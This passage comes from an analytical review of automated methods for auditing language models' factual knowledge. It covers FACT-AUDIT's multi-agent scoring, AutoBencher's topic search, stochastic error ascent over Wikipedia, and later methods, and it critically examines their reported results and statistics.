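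The process ends after the Appraiser has given three stop signals. Lin and colleagues presumably wait for three because, at temperature 1, it might give a single one by chance. The length of an audit therefore depends on when GPT-4o labels the list complete, not on how precise the audit's measurements are. Llama 2 13B failed more often than any other target model, yet its audit was the shortest, with 810 cases (27 scenarios of 30 cases each). The audit of the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B had 1,200 cases (40 scenarios).

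### Three scores from one set of grades

FACT-AUDIT reports three figures for each target model. For $N$ cases with grades $s_1, \dots, s_N$, they are

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } s_i \le 3}{N}$$

$$\text{flawed-justification rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with a correct verdict but a poor justification}}{N}$$

$$\text{average grade} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

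Lin and colleagues call the first the Insight Mastery Rate (IMR) and the second the Justification Flaw Rate (JFR). They treat the IMR as the main result. Its name is confusing because a high rate is bad for the target model. "Insight" refers to what the auditor learns about the model's limits.

GPT-4o failed 119 of its 990 cases (12.02%), and its flawed-justification rate was 3.55%. Both rates are shares of all cases, so subtracting the second from the first leaves 8.47%. If the Evaluator followed its instructions, that 8.47% were wrong verdicts, and GPT-4o reached the right verdict in about 91.5% of cases.

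Unlike the failure rate, the average grade also reflects how well a model does on the cases it passes. If two models each fail 20 cases in 100, but one usually gets a 5 on the rest and the other a 9, their average grades will be far apart.

A grade at or below the cut-off of 3 counts as a failure in the scoring, while a grade below the threshold of 4 marks a weak case that can guide later testing. Because grades are whole numbers, both rules pick out the same cases. They would differ only if grades could be fractional, since a 3.5 would then guide the search without counting as a failure. The Prober has a slightly stricter target of a grade below 3, so a case graded 3 counts as a failure but misses that target.

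### How GPT-4o failed the bamboo case

A correct verdict can still count as a failure if its justification is wrong. In one evidence-mode case, GPT-4o judged a claim about bamboo correctly but justified its verdict with a wrong unit conversion. The key point for this case mentions bamboo's annual growth rate, although the claim is about growth in a single day. None of the agents corrected this small mistake.

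Four passages accompany the claim. The first two, attributed to Wikipedia and Guinness World Records, give a maximum growth of 91 cm (36 inches) a day. The third, attributed to a University of Florida advisory service, limits such growth to particular tropical conditions. The fourth cites the Missouri Botanical Garden as saying most species grow much more slowly. The Inquirer is required to quote Wikipedia word for word, but only one passage is attributed to Wikipedia, and it reads like a paraphrase. However, the Quality Inspector's prompt also allows "other authority".

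GPT-4o, the target model here, had probably combined the 35 inches in the claim with the 91 cm in the evidence. The Evaluator accepted the verdict and gave the reply a 2. It correctly identified the wrong conversion, but it also criticized GPT-4o for not adequately addressing the special conditions that such rapid growth requires. The second criticism is harder to defend, because GPT-4o had written that the growth may be limited to specific tropical climates and conditions. The reference answer apparently emphasized these conditions more.

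The case adds one failure and one flawed justification to the scores, and it lowers the average grade. It counts as much towards the failure rate as calling a true claim false. The record also enters the memory, where it can influence the search. An agent that read the comment might next test unit conversions or claims that hold only under certain conditions, but only the unit conversion tests would follow from an actual mistake.

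The bamboo justification at least contains an error. In the Moon colony case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "Non-Factual", noting the lack of credible evidence and the scepticism in the thread. The Evaluator found nothing false in this but gave it a 3, partly because it hadn't discussed the users' doubts in detail or mentioned the Mars rumour. Qwen2.5-72B called the sewer alligators an urban legend and also got a 3, although the Evaluator described its reply as mostly accurate. Both models failed largely because they were less thorough than the reference answer, but their prompt hadn't asked for thoroughness. The flawed-justification rate therefore counts both false explanations and merely brief ones, and a developer would have to read the individual cases to tell them apart.

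FactArena, a later framework presented in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives the judges more guidance. Judges from several model families compare two target models' work side by side, looking for justifications that fit the verdict, include the essential facts, and are soundly reasoned and clear. FactArena also tests how well models break a claim into parts and gather evidence, while FACT-AUDIT supplies any evidence the target model gets. Written criteria should make the judgments easier to check, but a brief, correct justification could still lose to a longer one that includes more of the facts.

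## What did the FACT-AUDIT experiments find?

Lin and colleagues audited 13 language models from 2023 and 2024. Ten were open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral and Zhipu AI. The three proprietary models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. Each audit used between 810 and 1,200 cases. There don't seem to be any published FACT-AUDIT results for newer models, so the scores are dated, but they are still useful for judging the method.

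The table gives failure rates for each category of claim and overall. The last column is the flawed-justification rate (right verdict, poor explanation). All figures are percentages.

| Target model | Complex claims | Fake news | Social rumours | Overall | Flawed justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.05 | 10.56 | 10.48 | 12.02 | 3.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.08 | 10.42 | 15.00 | 16.00 | 3.50 |
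| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.71 | 15.00 | 18.57 | 24.34 | 5.96 |
| Gemini Pro | 30.21 | 19.39 | 32.86 | 27.25 | 8.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.97 | 21.54 | 36.67 | 31.76 | 8.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.56 | 25.00 | 38.33 | 34.10 | 12.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.79 | 33.75 | 46.25 | 38.67 | 15.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.67 | 35.48 | 44.07 | 39.70 | 26.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.67 | 32.73 | 62.86 | 45.49 | 20.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.83 | 36.39 | 47.62 | 47.52 | 16.77 |
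| GLM-4 9B | 52.73 | 51.67 | 50.00 | 51.67 | 15.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.21 | 47.50 | 59.05 | 54.79 | 23.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.67 | 55.33 | 48.10 | 57.28 | 19.50 |

All 13 models failed complex claims more often than fake news, though the gap ranged from one point for GLM-4 9B to 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning that complex claims require. Because the pattern held in 13 separate audits, it is probably the most reliable result in the table, at least for tests written by GPT-4o. Social rumours showed no such pattern, as they were the hardest category for four models and the easiest for three.

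Lin and colleagues say the models rank as people would expect, and broadly they do, with the proprietary models and the largest Qwen model at the top. But Llama 2 13B's failure rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of the smaller Llama 2 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B's was nine points higher than that of its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. These differences may be partly due to each model facing a different test. The two Llama 2 models also appear to be base versions, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, while the other open models were instruction-tuned. Some of the Llama 2 models' failures may therefore reflect trouble responding properly to the prompt.

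It is hard to say how much of the ranking is due to chance, because Lin and colleagues describe their results as averages over three runs but don't report how much the runs differed. Every failure rate in the table works out to a whole number of cases (241 of 990 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example), which would be very unlikely for averages of three runs. If the figures come from a single run, each has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B are effectively tied.

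The flawed-justification rates don't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that when a model is good at verdicts, most of its low grades tend to come from poor justifications. An appendix lists such cases as 72.3% of GPT-4o's failures. But the main results imply about 30% (3.55 divided by 12.02), and the appendix's figures for the three categories are all below 31%, so the 72.3% must be a mistake. The share is 22% for Qwen2.5-72B and 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is highest, at 67%, for Gemma 2 9B, a much weaker model. The strongest models mostly failed because their verdicts were wrong, and a test that scored only verdicts would have caught those failures too.

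Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate was 52.7% for politics, about 43% for both finance and law, and 24.3% for healthcare. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model is particularly good at checking medical facts. GPT-4o may also have written easier claims about medicine than about politics, and only a second model's results on the same cases could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Human-written seeds

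GPT-4o writes FACT-AUDIT's seed cases, which might make them unusually easy or hard. To test this, Lin and colleagues repeated three audits with seeds from Pinocchio, a fact-checking benchmark that Hu and colleagues compiled from earlier datasets in 2024, and found that the failure rates barely changed.

| Target model | GPT-4o's seeds | Pinocchio's seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.24% | 55.83% |
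| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.97% | 39.62% |
| GPT-4o | 14.05% | 14.24% |

The comparison seems to cover only complex claims. With GPT-4o's seeds, the rates for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o match their complex-claim rates in the main results. Llama 3.1 8B's complex-claim rate in the main results, 55.83%, appears here under Pinocchio's seeds instead, so its two entries may have been swapped. Leaving out fake news and rumours would make sense because Pinocchio focuses on complex claims, but the experiment would then not test seeds in those categories.

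Even for complex claims, the check isn't very sensitive. If ten of the 30 cases in each scenario are seeds, the Prober writes the other 20 regardless of which seeds the audit starts with. A ten-point difference in how often a model fails the seeds would then change the overall failure rate by only about three points, unless the seeds also influenced the Prober. The close agreement is also a little odd, because two audits with around 400 cases each would usually differ by a point or more through chance alone, yet all three pairs are within 0.7 points.

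Pinocchio has its own answer key, so Lin and colleagues could have compared the Evaluator agent's reference answers with that key for the same claims. This would have been a more important test than the one they ran, but they don't report doing it.

### How the cases look to human raters

Lin and colleagues also had three professional fact-checking annotators rate 450 samples, 150 each from FACT-AUDIT, Pinocchio and LLMFake. Chen and Shu published LLMFake, a collection of misinformation written by language models, in 2024. The annotators scored each sample from 1 to 3 on six criteria. Higher scores are better on every criterion except redundancy.

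| Criterion | FACT-AUDIT | Pinocchio | LLMFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (lower is better) | 1.22 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Diversity | 2.62 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Coverage | 2.58 | 2.14 | 1.65 |
| Readability | 2.91 | 2.86 | 2.43 |
| Suitability | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.78 |
| Fairness | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.53 |

FACT-AUDIT did clearly better than LLMFake and Pinocchio on redundancy, diversity and coverage. This advantage comes partly from its design, because FACT-AUDIT covers three categories of claim, while LLMFake contains only fake news and Pinocchio concentrates on complex claims. The three were practically tied on fairness (whether the material is balanced) and suitability for evaluating fact-checking. The annotators agreed reasonably well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.681, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and colleagues don't mention whether the annotators knew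 which dataset each sample came from.

All six scores measure how the data look to a reader. A varied and readable set of claims could still have wrong reference answers, or test skills that have little to do with the errors a model makes in practice.

### Did the search find weak spots?

The evidence that FACT-AUDIT's added scenarios target weak spots is mildly encouraging. The Appraiser agent added a scenario on aggregated statistics for Qwen2.5-72B, and it became one of that model's two hardest scenarios for complex claims, along with multi-step reasoning. But the hardest scenario of all, headlines or captions that don't match the article, was on the list from the start.

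One success could be luck, so it helps to count all the additions. The shortest audit covered 27 scenarios, so the shared starting list had at most 27, and the Appraiser added at least 13 of Qwen2.5-72B's 40. Lin and colleagues report that eight of the new scenarios (four for complex claims, three for fake news and one for rumours) had failure rates above the model's average. That is at most about 60% of the additions. If the Appraiser had proposed reasonable scenarios without using the model's failures, perhaps half would still have been harder than average.

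Lin and colleagues found that the target model's failure rate fell with more iterations and then levelled off. This is puzzling because the Prober agent learns from earlier results and tries to write cases that the model will fail, so the rate should rise. They think that using more cases gives a more comprehensive evaluation and identifies the cases that reflect the model's real weaknesses.

This is partly right. Suppose a model fails four of ten seed cases and then five of the Prober's 20. The failure rate drops from 40% to 30%, but the audit has found five more failures, and some may be of a new kind. An estimate from 30 cases is also steadier than one from ten. But in this example the Prober finds failures less often than the Inquirer agent, which wrote the seeds without seeing any of the model's answers. If the goal is to find weaknesses efficiently, asking the Inquirer for 20 more seeds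 would have worked better.

Several features of FACT-AUDIT could explain the fall:

- The Prober has to choose a new topic each time. If a model fails a case about bamboo because it converts units badly, the Prober can't write another about bamboo, and it may move on to something the model knows well.
- The Prober may not be able to tell why the model failed, since its prompt template leaves out the model's answers.
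- The Prober may supply evidence more often than the Inquirer does, and models found cases with evidence easiest.

Lin and colleagues could check the last explanation by plotting the curve separately for each test mode.

The levelling off may mean even less, because it isn't clear whether the curve shows the failure rate for each new round or for all cases so far. A cumulative rate flattens automatically, since each new case has less effect on it. By the thirtieth case in a scenario, if new cases had a failure rate ten points below the running average, each would lower that average by only about a third of a point. The curve would look almost flat while the search was still getting worse at finding failures.

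Lin and colleagues also offer a short mathematical proof that the audit converges. Let $p(x)$ be how common a case is in the real world, $F(x)$ how badly the target model handles it, and $q_i(x)$ how likely the audit is to choose it in round $i$. They assume that

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_{i+1}}[F(x)\,p(x)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q_i}[F(x)\,p(x)]$$

Each round puts more weight on cases that are common and that the model handles badly. FACT-AUDIT concludes that the variance of the estimate $F(x)\,p(x)/q_i(x)$ falls from round to round, so the audit becomes more precise than ordinary random sampling.

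This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose there are two equally common topics, and $F$ is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other. If the audit divides its questions evenly, the left-hand quantity is 0.15 and the variance is 0.01. If it moves 95% of its questions to the harder topic, the quantity rises to 0.195, as the assumption requires, but the variance rises to about 0.15 because the few remaining questions on the easier topic need very large weights. Some concentration on weak spots improves precision (the best split here gives the harder topic two-thirds of the questions), but too much reduces it.

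The assumption is also doubtful. Lin and colleagues treat all cases as equally common, so the assumption means that the target model does worse on average in each round. The falling curve doesn't support the idea that later cases are harder, although it covers probing within scenarios, while the assumption is about updates to the list of scenarios.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents ATAD, a different kind of audit that did make its questions harder. It tests reasoning about text, for example by asking which sentence doesn't belong in a paragraph. A Teacher agent writes a problem, an Orchestrator checks it and a Student tries to solve it. If the Student succeeds, the Orchestrator reads the Student's explanation and advises the Teacher on how to make the same problem harder.

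Yoa and colleagues followed problems through four levels of difficulty. When GPT-4o played all three roles, the average accuracy of the models they evaluated fell from 83.9% at the first level to 70.9% at the fourth. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in all three roles, it fell from 81.7% to 60.3%. These averages include models that had no part in writing the problems, so the drop doesn't only reflect one Student's weaknesses. Some of it may still come from flawed problems, because the Orchestrator is instructed to be lenient when it checks harder versions. Even so, using the Student's explanation to rework a problem looks more promising than changing the topic every time.

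### Are several agents better than one?

Lin and colleagues didn't test whether FACT-AUDIT ranks models in the same order as a fixed benchmark, which they could have done by running all 13 models on Pinocchio. Different rankings would have shown that the choice of test matters, though not which test was wrong. They also didn't test whether the failures predict errors in real use. That would require following people who check real claims with these models and seeing whether, say, Qwen2.5-72B misleads them about statistics more often than about other things.

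FACT-AUDIT also doesn't compare the five agents with a single one. All five run on GPT-4o, so dividing the work adds no knowledge. It could still help, since an agent with one job gets a shorter prompt and a second agent might notice mistakes that the first overlooked, but a single agent with one long prompt might do just as well.

Research on similar systems gives only a partial answer. In *BenchAgents*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) use four GPT-4o agents to plan a benchmark, generate its questions, verify them and evaluate the answers. They argue that dividing the work makes problems in the process easier to locate, and acknowledge that it takes more computation than a single call to a model. Their main experiments don't test one agent doing the whole job, but they do compare the verifying agent with human annotators on 50 questions from each of two benchmarks.

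For calendar-scheduling problems, the verifier agreed with the annotators 86% to 96% of the time, depending on the criterion. For writing tasks with many constraints, it agreed with them only 76% of the time on whether all the constraints could be met at once. The verifier judged that they could be in 73% of all the writing tasks. If the true share is close to that, an agent that approved every task would have agreed with the annotators nearly as often. Human developers also reviewed the agents' plans and code, so the quality of the finished benchmarks isn't due to the agents alone.

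The broadest comparison between one agent and several measured how well they solve tasks, not how well they write tests. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran six multi-agent systems and a single agent on ten benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1. Only EvoAgent had a higher overall accuracy than the single agent (79.7% against 76.7%), and it used 27% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower than the single agent. In a separate test of research and tool use, which the researchers ran only once, EvoAgent lost its advantage, and another system, Jarvis, scored nine points higher than the single agent.

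Adding agents can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. ChatEval, in which several agents discuss an answer, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. In 371 of its attempts at school mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues found that 36 answers went from right to wrong between the first agent's reply and the final output, while only six went from wrong to right. FACT-AUDIT's Evaluator also combines several drafts into one reference answer, but by voting instead of discussion. Future work could check how often the vote discards a correct draft.

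The most relevant evidence comes from Yoa and colleagues, who had GPT-4o agents write ATAD problems without the Orchestrator. Four models scored between 65% and 68% on these problems, compared with about 72% on problems the Orchestrator had checked. Much of the unchecked test's extra difficulty apparently came from bad questions. Acting as a reviewer, GPT-4o approved only 38% of the unchecked problems and 87% of the checked ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 56% and 90%. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved at least 99% of both, so its reviews are of little use.

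No human reviewed the problems in this comparison, and the reviewers used much the same criteria as the Orchestrator, which favours the checked version. The experiment also shows only that a checking step helps, and a single agent checking its own problems might do equally well. The result still matters for FACT-AUDIT because the Prober's cases apparently skip the Quality Inspector. Running those cases through the Quality Inspector and seeing whether the failure rates drop would be a simple way to find out how many of the failures come from bad questions.

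## How can an auditor search a knowledge base for what a model gets wrong?

In closed-book FACT-AUDIT cases, GPT-4o generates the claims and works out the correct verdicts from memory. An auditor can instead start from documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and have a language model write questions whose answers are in the text. The target model has to answer without seeing the text, so the question writer needs good reading comprehension but not more factual knowledge than the target model. The auditor still has to choose which documents to use, since English Wikipedia has about seven million articles.

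### Defining a good test before searching for one

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, define a good test in numbers and then search for topics that score well. They also built tests of mathematics, other languages and safety, but the knowledge questions are the ones that matter here. For these, a topic must be salient, meaning that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. Three other measures depend on how a group of models does on questions about the topic. If $v_m$ is the accuracy of model $m$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average accuracy, then

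$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \max_m v_m$$

$$\text{separability} = \operatorname{mean}_m |v_m - \bar{v}|$$

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \operatorname{rankcorr}(\hat{v}, v)$$

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is how far the models' scores typically are from their average. Novelty depends on a regression that predicts each model's accuracy, $\hat{v}$, from its scores on existing benchmarks. It is 0 if the models rank exactly as predicted and 2 if the order is reversed.

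AutoBencher searches for the salient topic that maximizes novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. Suppose three models answer 50%, 60% and 70% of the questions on a topic correctly, and earlier benchmarks ranked them in the same order. Novelty is then 0, difficulty is 0.30 and separability is about 0.067, so the total is about 0.97.

In each round of AutoBencher's search, GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics. For each salient topic, it reads relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions with answers. A weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mistral 7B, answers the questions without the articles. GPT-4 Turbo receives the scores (for example, 90% on the Second World War and 70% on the history of science) before it proposes five more topics. After eight rounds, AutoBencher picks the topic with the highest total, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new set of 300 to 500 questions about it. The new questions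 are sensible because a topic can look hard by chance when it is tested with only 50.

The search is adaptive, but its product is a fixed benchmark.

### What made AutoBencher's questions hard?

Li and colleagues report that AutoBencher found 22% more model errors than existing benchmarks. The table gives the best model's percentage error rate on four sets of questions. The existing questions come from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exams.

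| Questions | History | Economics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10.3 | 5.6 | 40.0 | 18.6 |
| AutoBencher, without seeing earlier scores | 25.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| AutoBencher | 44.0 | 32.1 | 47.5 | 41.2 |
| Human-written, on AutoBencher's topics | 26.9 | 13.0 | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The 22% is therefore a difference in percentage points, and the error rate more than doubled. Accuracies in an appendix imply a larger gain of about 31 points, mainly because they put the best model's error rate on the MMLU science questions at 19% instead of 40%.

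Adapting to earlier scores roughly doubled the best model's average error rate, compared with having GPT-4 Turbo propose topics without seeing any scores. The source documents mattered even more. Without them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions so easy that the difficulty score was 0.0 and the median model got 95% right. Bai and colleagues' questions, which GPT-4 wrote from memory, were also too easy. ChatGPT answers over 97% of them correctly, compared with around 60% of AutoBencher's.

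To check the answer key, crowd workers compared each answer with a Wikipedia paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had selected, or with the whole article if the paragraph didn't settle it. They found errors in 7.2% of the history answers, 6.7% of the science answers and 3.3% of the economics answers. Even if every error in the key counted against the best model, these errors would explain only about six of the 41 points.

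But an answer can match the article and still fit the question badly. One question is what happened to ammonoids, which are extinct molluscs, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. The expected answer is "a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event", so a model that described their losses in the main event would presumably get no credit.

The last row of the table helps show whether the difficulty comes from the topics or from the questions themselves. Li and colleagues asked crowd workers with access to Wikipedia to write challenging questions on AutoBencher's topics. Their questions were much easier than GPT-4 Turbo's, so most of the extra difficulty came from how GPT-4 Turbo wrote its questions.

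The same experiment also casts doubt on some of the weaknesses that AutoBencher found. Google's Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth or seventh of 17 models, but it came 16th on secret societies, 15th on Fordism (mass production as Henry Ford practised it) and 14th on the Permian extinction. On the human-written questions it came 8th, 15th and 5th respectively, so only the weakness on Fordism clearly appeared with both sets of questions.

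### Following errors through Wikipedia

AutoBencher relies on a language model to guess which topics will be hard. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, replace the guess with a similarity search. Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), tests paragraphs that resemble those the target model has already failed. The knowledge base is a copy of English Wikipedia with 7.1 million documents and 28.8 million paragraphs. (A "paragraph" here is a section of an article.)

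The stated aim is to find the set of paragraphs $S$ in the knowledge base $K$ with the highest error rate $T_S$, at a cost below the budget $C$:

$$\max_{S \subset K} T_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(S) < C, \qquad T_S = \frac{\text{wrong answers to questions from } S}{\text{all questions from } S}$$

Taken literally, this isn't quite what an auditor wants, because a single paragraph on which the model gets everything wrong would be a perfect solution. In practice, SEA keeps adding paragraphs until it has spent the budget:

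1. SEA draws 40 paragraphs, spread evenly over Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each one, along with rephrased versions, to make 25 per paragraph.
2. The target model answers the 1,000 questions. Each paragraph with more than half its questions wrong becomes a lead, and SEA removes it from the knowledge base so that the search can't return to it.
3. For each lead, SEA retrieves the 50 most similar paragraphs. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To save time, it compares the lead with article abstracts first, and then with paragraphs from the closest articles.
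4. SEA draws 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random as the next batch.
5. SEA checks how productive each lead has been by averaging the error rates of the paragraphs it led to, directly or through later leads. It drops leads with an average below 50%.
6. The process repeats from the new batch and stops when the budget runs out.

Suppose a target model misses 300 of the first 1,000 questions, and SEA uses five of the tested paragraphs as leads for finding similar ones. One lead lists an artist's exhibitions (17 of 25 questions wrong), and another describes a railway line (14 of 25 wrong). SEA retrieves up to 250 paragraphs similar to the leads and tests the model on 40 of them. The model misses 62% of the questions on the eight paragraphs found through the exhibition list but only 30% on the six found through the railway paragraph, so SEA keeps the first lead and drops the second. If the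 model misses 420 of the 1,000 questions in this round, its error rate is 42% for the round and 36% overall. The third batch will probably include more paragraphs about exhibitions.

This example counts every paragraph that a lead produced, but Song and colleagues describe a graph that contains only paragraphs with error rates above 50%. The average in such a graph could never fall below the 50% threshold, so the rule would drop only leads that produced nothing. Their code presumably works more like the example.

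### Does following errors work?

Song and colleagues ran SEA for 20 rounds on each of eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Error rates rose as the search went on, though only slightly for GPT-4o mini. When they tested four of the models on randomly chosen paragraphs instead, the overall error rate barely rose. The results for SEA without the pruning step fell between those for random selection and the full method.

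This is better evidence of a working search than FACT-AUDIT's falling failure rate. The results probably differ because FACT-AUDIT's Prober must change the topic each time, while SEA stays close to the model's most recent errors.

A search that stays close to what it has already found can end up on unimportant topics. In a run where the first batch came from anywhere in Wikipedia, the failures were mostly about sport, including baseball, American football and college football polls, along with music, railway projects and Russian localities. GPT-4o also missed questions that few users will ever ask, such as what year James B. Stump received a doctorate from Boston University and which art space showed Clare Kenny's "If I was a Rich Girl" in 2019.

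SEA has no equivalent of AutoBencher's rule about page views, although adding one would be easy. Such a rule wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a popular article can still yield trivial questions. Raters judged about a third of AutoBencher's economics questions to be of low importance or none. (MMLU's economics questions did slightly worse, at 42%.)

A model that fails on one paragraph also doesn't fail on similar ones as reliably as the method might suggest. Song and colleagues trained a small language model to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would miss most questions about it. The best version was right 68% of the time.

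### SEA against AutoBencher

Across the eight models, the average error rate was 0.38 on SEA's questions and 0.30 on AutoBencher's. On 2,000 questions, that is about 760 errors compared with 600, or 26.7% more. The gap was wider for DeepSeek-V3, with rates of 0.42 and 0.26.

The comparison gives SEA two advantages. Song and colleagues had AutoBencher build one common set of 2,000 questions for all the models, while SEA searched separately for each model's weak spots. The comparison also measures only how often the models fail, whereas AutoBencher was designed to find salient questions that separate the models and rank them in unexpected ways. On this evidence, SEA is still the better choice for an auditor who wants a list of one model's errors. AutoBencher's common set is more useful as a test to give to many models, even though it finds fewer errors.

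Song and colleagues also claim that finding each error cost one-ninth as much as with AutoBencher. This is plausible because AutoBencher writes and tests questions on many topics before it settles on one. A 20-round SEA search cost between $29 and $77 per model. Using GPT-4o to write the questions accounted for about $30 of that, and most of the variation came from reasoning models, which produce long answers even to multiple-choice questions.

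### Forty times as many errors as what?

SEA reportedly found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) on the same budget. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces ACD as a way to explore, without source documents, what a model can and can't do. One model, the "scientist", invents a type of task and writes two examples, with code or a language model to score them. The target model makes five attempts and passes if at least 60% succeed. GPT-4o then compares the new type of task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".

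Most of the tasks have little to do with factual knowledge. With GPT-4o as both scientist and target, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 types of task, including logic puzzles, code, poems, recipes and contracts. GPT-4o passed about 89% of them. In one failure, it had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12.

ACD counts each type of task a model fails as an error, while SEA counts each paragraph on which the model gets more than half the questions wrong. ACD discards near-duplicates, while SEA searches for them. If a model doesn't know where 30 artists have exhibited, SEA can count up to 30 errors, but ACD's novelty check would probably discard most of them as repetitions.

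The ratio is also statistically fragile. The budget of 20,000 calls to the target model covers 800 paragraphs at 25 questions each. SEA found 55.8 times as many failures in DeepSeek-V3 as ACD did, so ACD can have found at most 14. Three or four more or fewer failures in ACD's count would change the ratio by about a quarter.

Song and colleagues report that SEA's cost per error is 599 times lower than ACD's, which is inconsistent with the two methods having equal budgets. If both spent the same amount, finding 40.7 times as many errors would make each error 40.7 times cheaper to find. The reported figure is about 15 times larger than that, which is close to the number of wrong answers expected from an error-prone paragraph (at least 13 of 25). It may therefore come from counting individual wrong answers for SEA but failed types of task for ACD.

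SEA is very probably better than ACD at finding factual errors, because ACD wasn't built for that. But the figure of 40.7 is almost useless for judging how much better. A fairer test would have both methods write factual questions, group the failures by subject and count the groups.

### Documents compared with free invention

The main advantage of starting from documents is that readers can check the answer key against the source. If SEA's key gives 2000 as the year of Stump's doctorate, a reader can verify the date in the article. For closed-book claims, FACT-AUDIT provides only GPT-4o's verdict.

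SEA's answer key may still be less reliable than it looks. Students checked 1,000 random SEA questions against the source paragraphs and found no wrong answers. But when Song and colleagues took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had missed and asked them again with the retrieved text attached, it got only 28.6% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They conclude that GPT-4o relied on its memory over the text. That may be part of the reason, but a model should do far better than chance when the text it is given contains the answer. Ambiguous questions, the wrong text or a fault in how the program read the replies could also explain the result. Faulty questions would be more common in this sample than among random questions, since it contains only questions that GPT-4o had apparently failed.

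An auditor who searches through documents can also list exactly what was tested. Twenty rounds of SEA test 800 paragraphs, or about 0.003% of the knowledge base. When a model invents the tasks freely, coverage depends on the subjects it tends to choose. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the tasks shifted towards subjects such as quantum biology and invented languages.

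SEA can only test what Wikipedia contains, so it cannot produce a fresh rumour. It also writes questions from one paragraph at a time, so it rarely tests whether a model can combine evidence from several sources. FACT-AUDIT's agents can invent both kinds of case, although they may get the verdicts wrong.

SEA is also limited by its multiple-choice format, whereas AutoBencher asks for short written answers, which a language model grades. A model that knows nothing can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so an error rate of 50% means that it knows roughly a third of the answers and guesses the rest. SEA's scores also record only that the model chose a wrong option, so they miss any false details it would add in an open answer. Song and colleagues rewrote five missed questions as open ones and gave them to GPT-4o. When asked which event had included a series by the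 photographer Mimi Cherono Ng'ok, it named the 2019 Whitney Biennial instead of African Photography Encounters, then explained at length how the Biennial had raised the photographer's profile.

### Searches from 2026

ProbeLLM, from Huang and colleagues, is the closest successor to these methods and is designed to avoid getting stuck in one area. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark and grows a tree of new ones. Some branches change a name or detail in an earlier question, much as SEA looks for similar paragraphs, while others must move to a topic the search has neglected. The question writer can search the web or run code to establish the answer, instead of relying on a fixed collection of documents.

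To decide which question $v$ to build on next, among those that grew from the same parent $u$, ProbeLLM computes

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

$N(v)$ is the number of times the search has built on $v$, and $E(v)$ is how many of those attempts produced a failure. The first term favours questions that have led to failures, and the second favours questions that the search has hardly tried. If $\beta$ is 1 and $N(u)$ is 20, a question with four failures in five attempts scores 1.57 and one with a single failure in two attempts scores 1.72, so the search tries the second one next.

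In tests on Llama 3.1 8B that started from MMLU questions, the model failed 86% of ProbeLLM's cases and 67% of AutoDetect's. ProbeLLM's failures also fell into clearer groups, since a clustering program left 37% of them ungrouped, compared with 61% of AutoDetect's. Huang and colleagues didn't compare ProbeLLM with SEA or AutoBencher, so it isn't clear whether its more elaborate search works better than retrieving similar paragraphs.

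An auditor can also search for uncertainty instead of errors. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use reinforcement learning to train an agent that asks questions. The agent earns a reward when the target model's uncertainty changes sharply from one question to the next, which they take as a sign that the questions have crossed the boundary of what the model knows. They tried the method on three small, older models.

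Searching this way needs no answer key, but it can't detect confident mistakes. A model that is wrongly sure the Treaty of Versailles took effect in 1919 would appear to know the answer. The method also requires the target model's word probabilities, which SEA doesn't need. Wang and Lu mention an earlier method, KGLens, that keeps an outside standard of truth. It searches for a model's blind spots using a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things.

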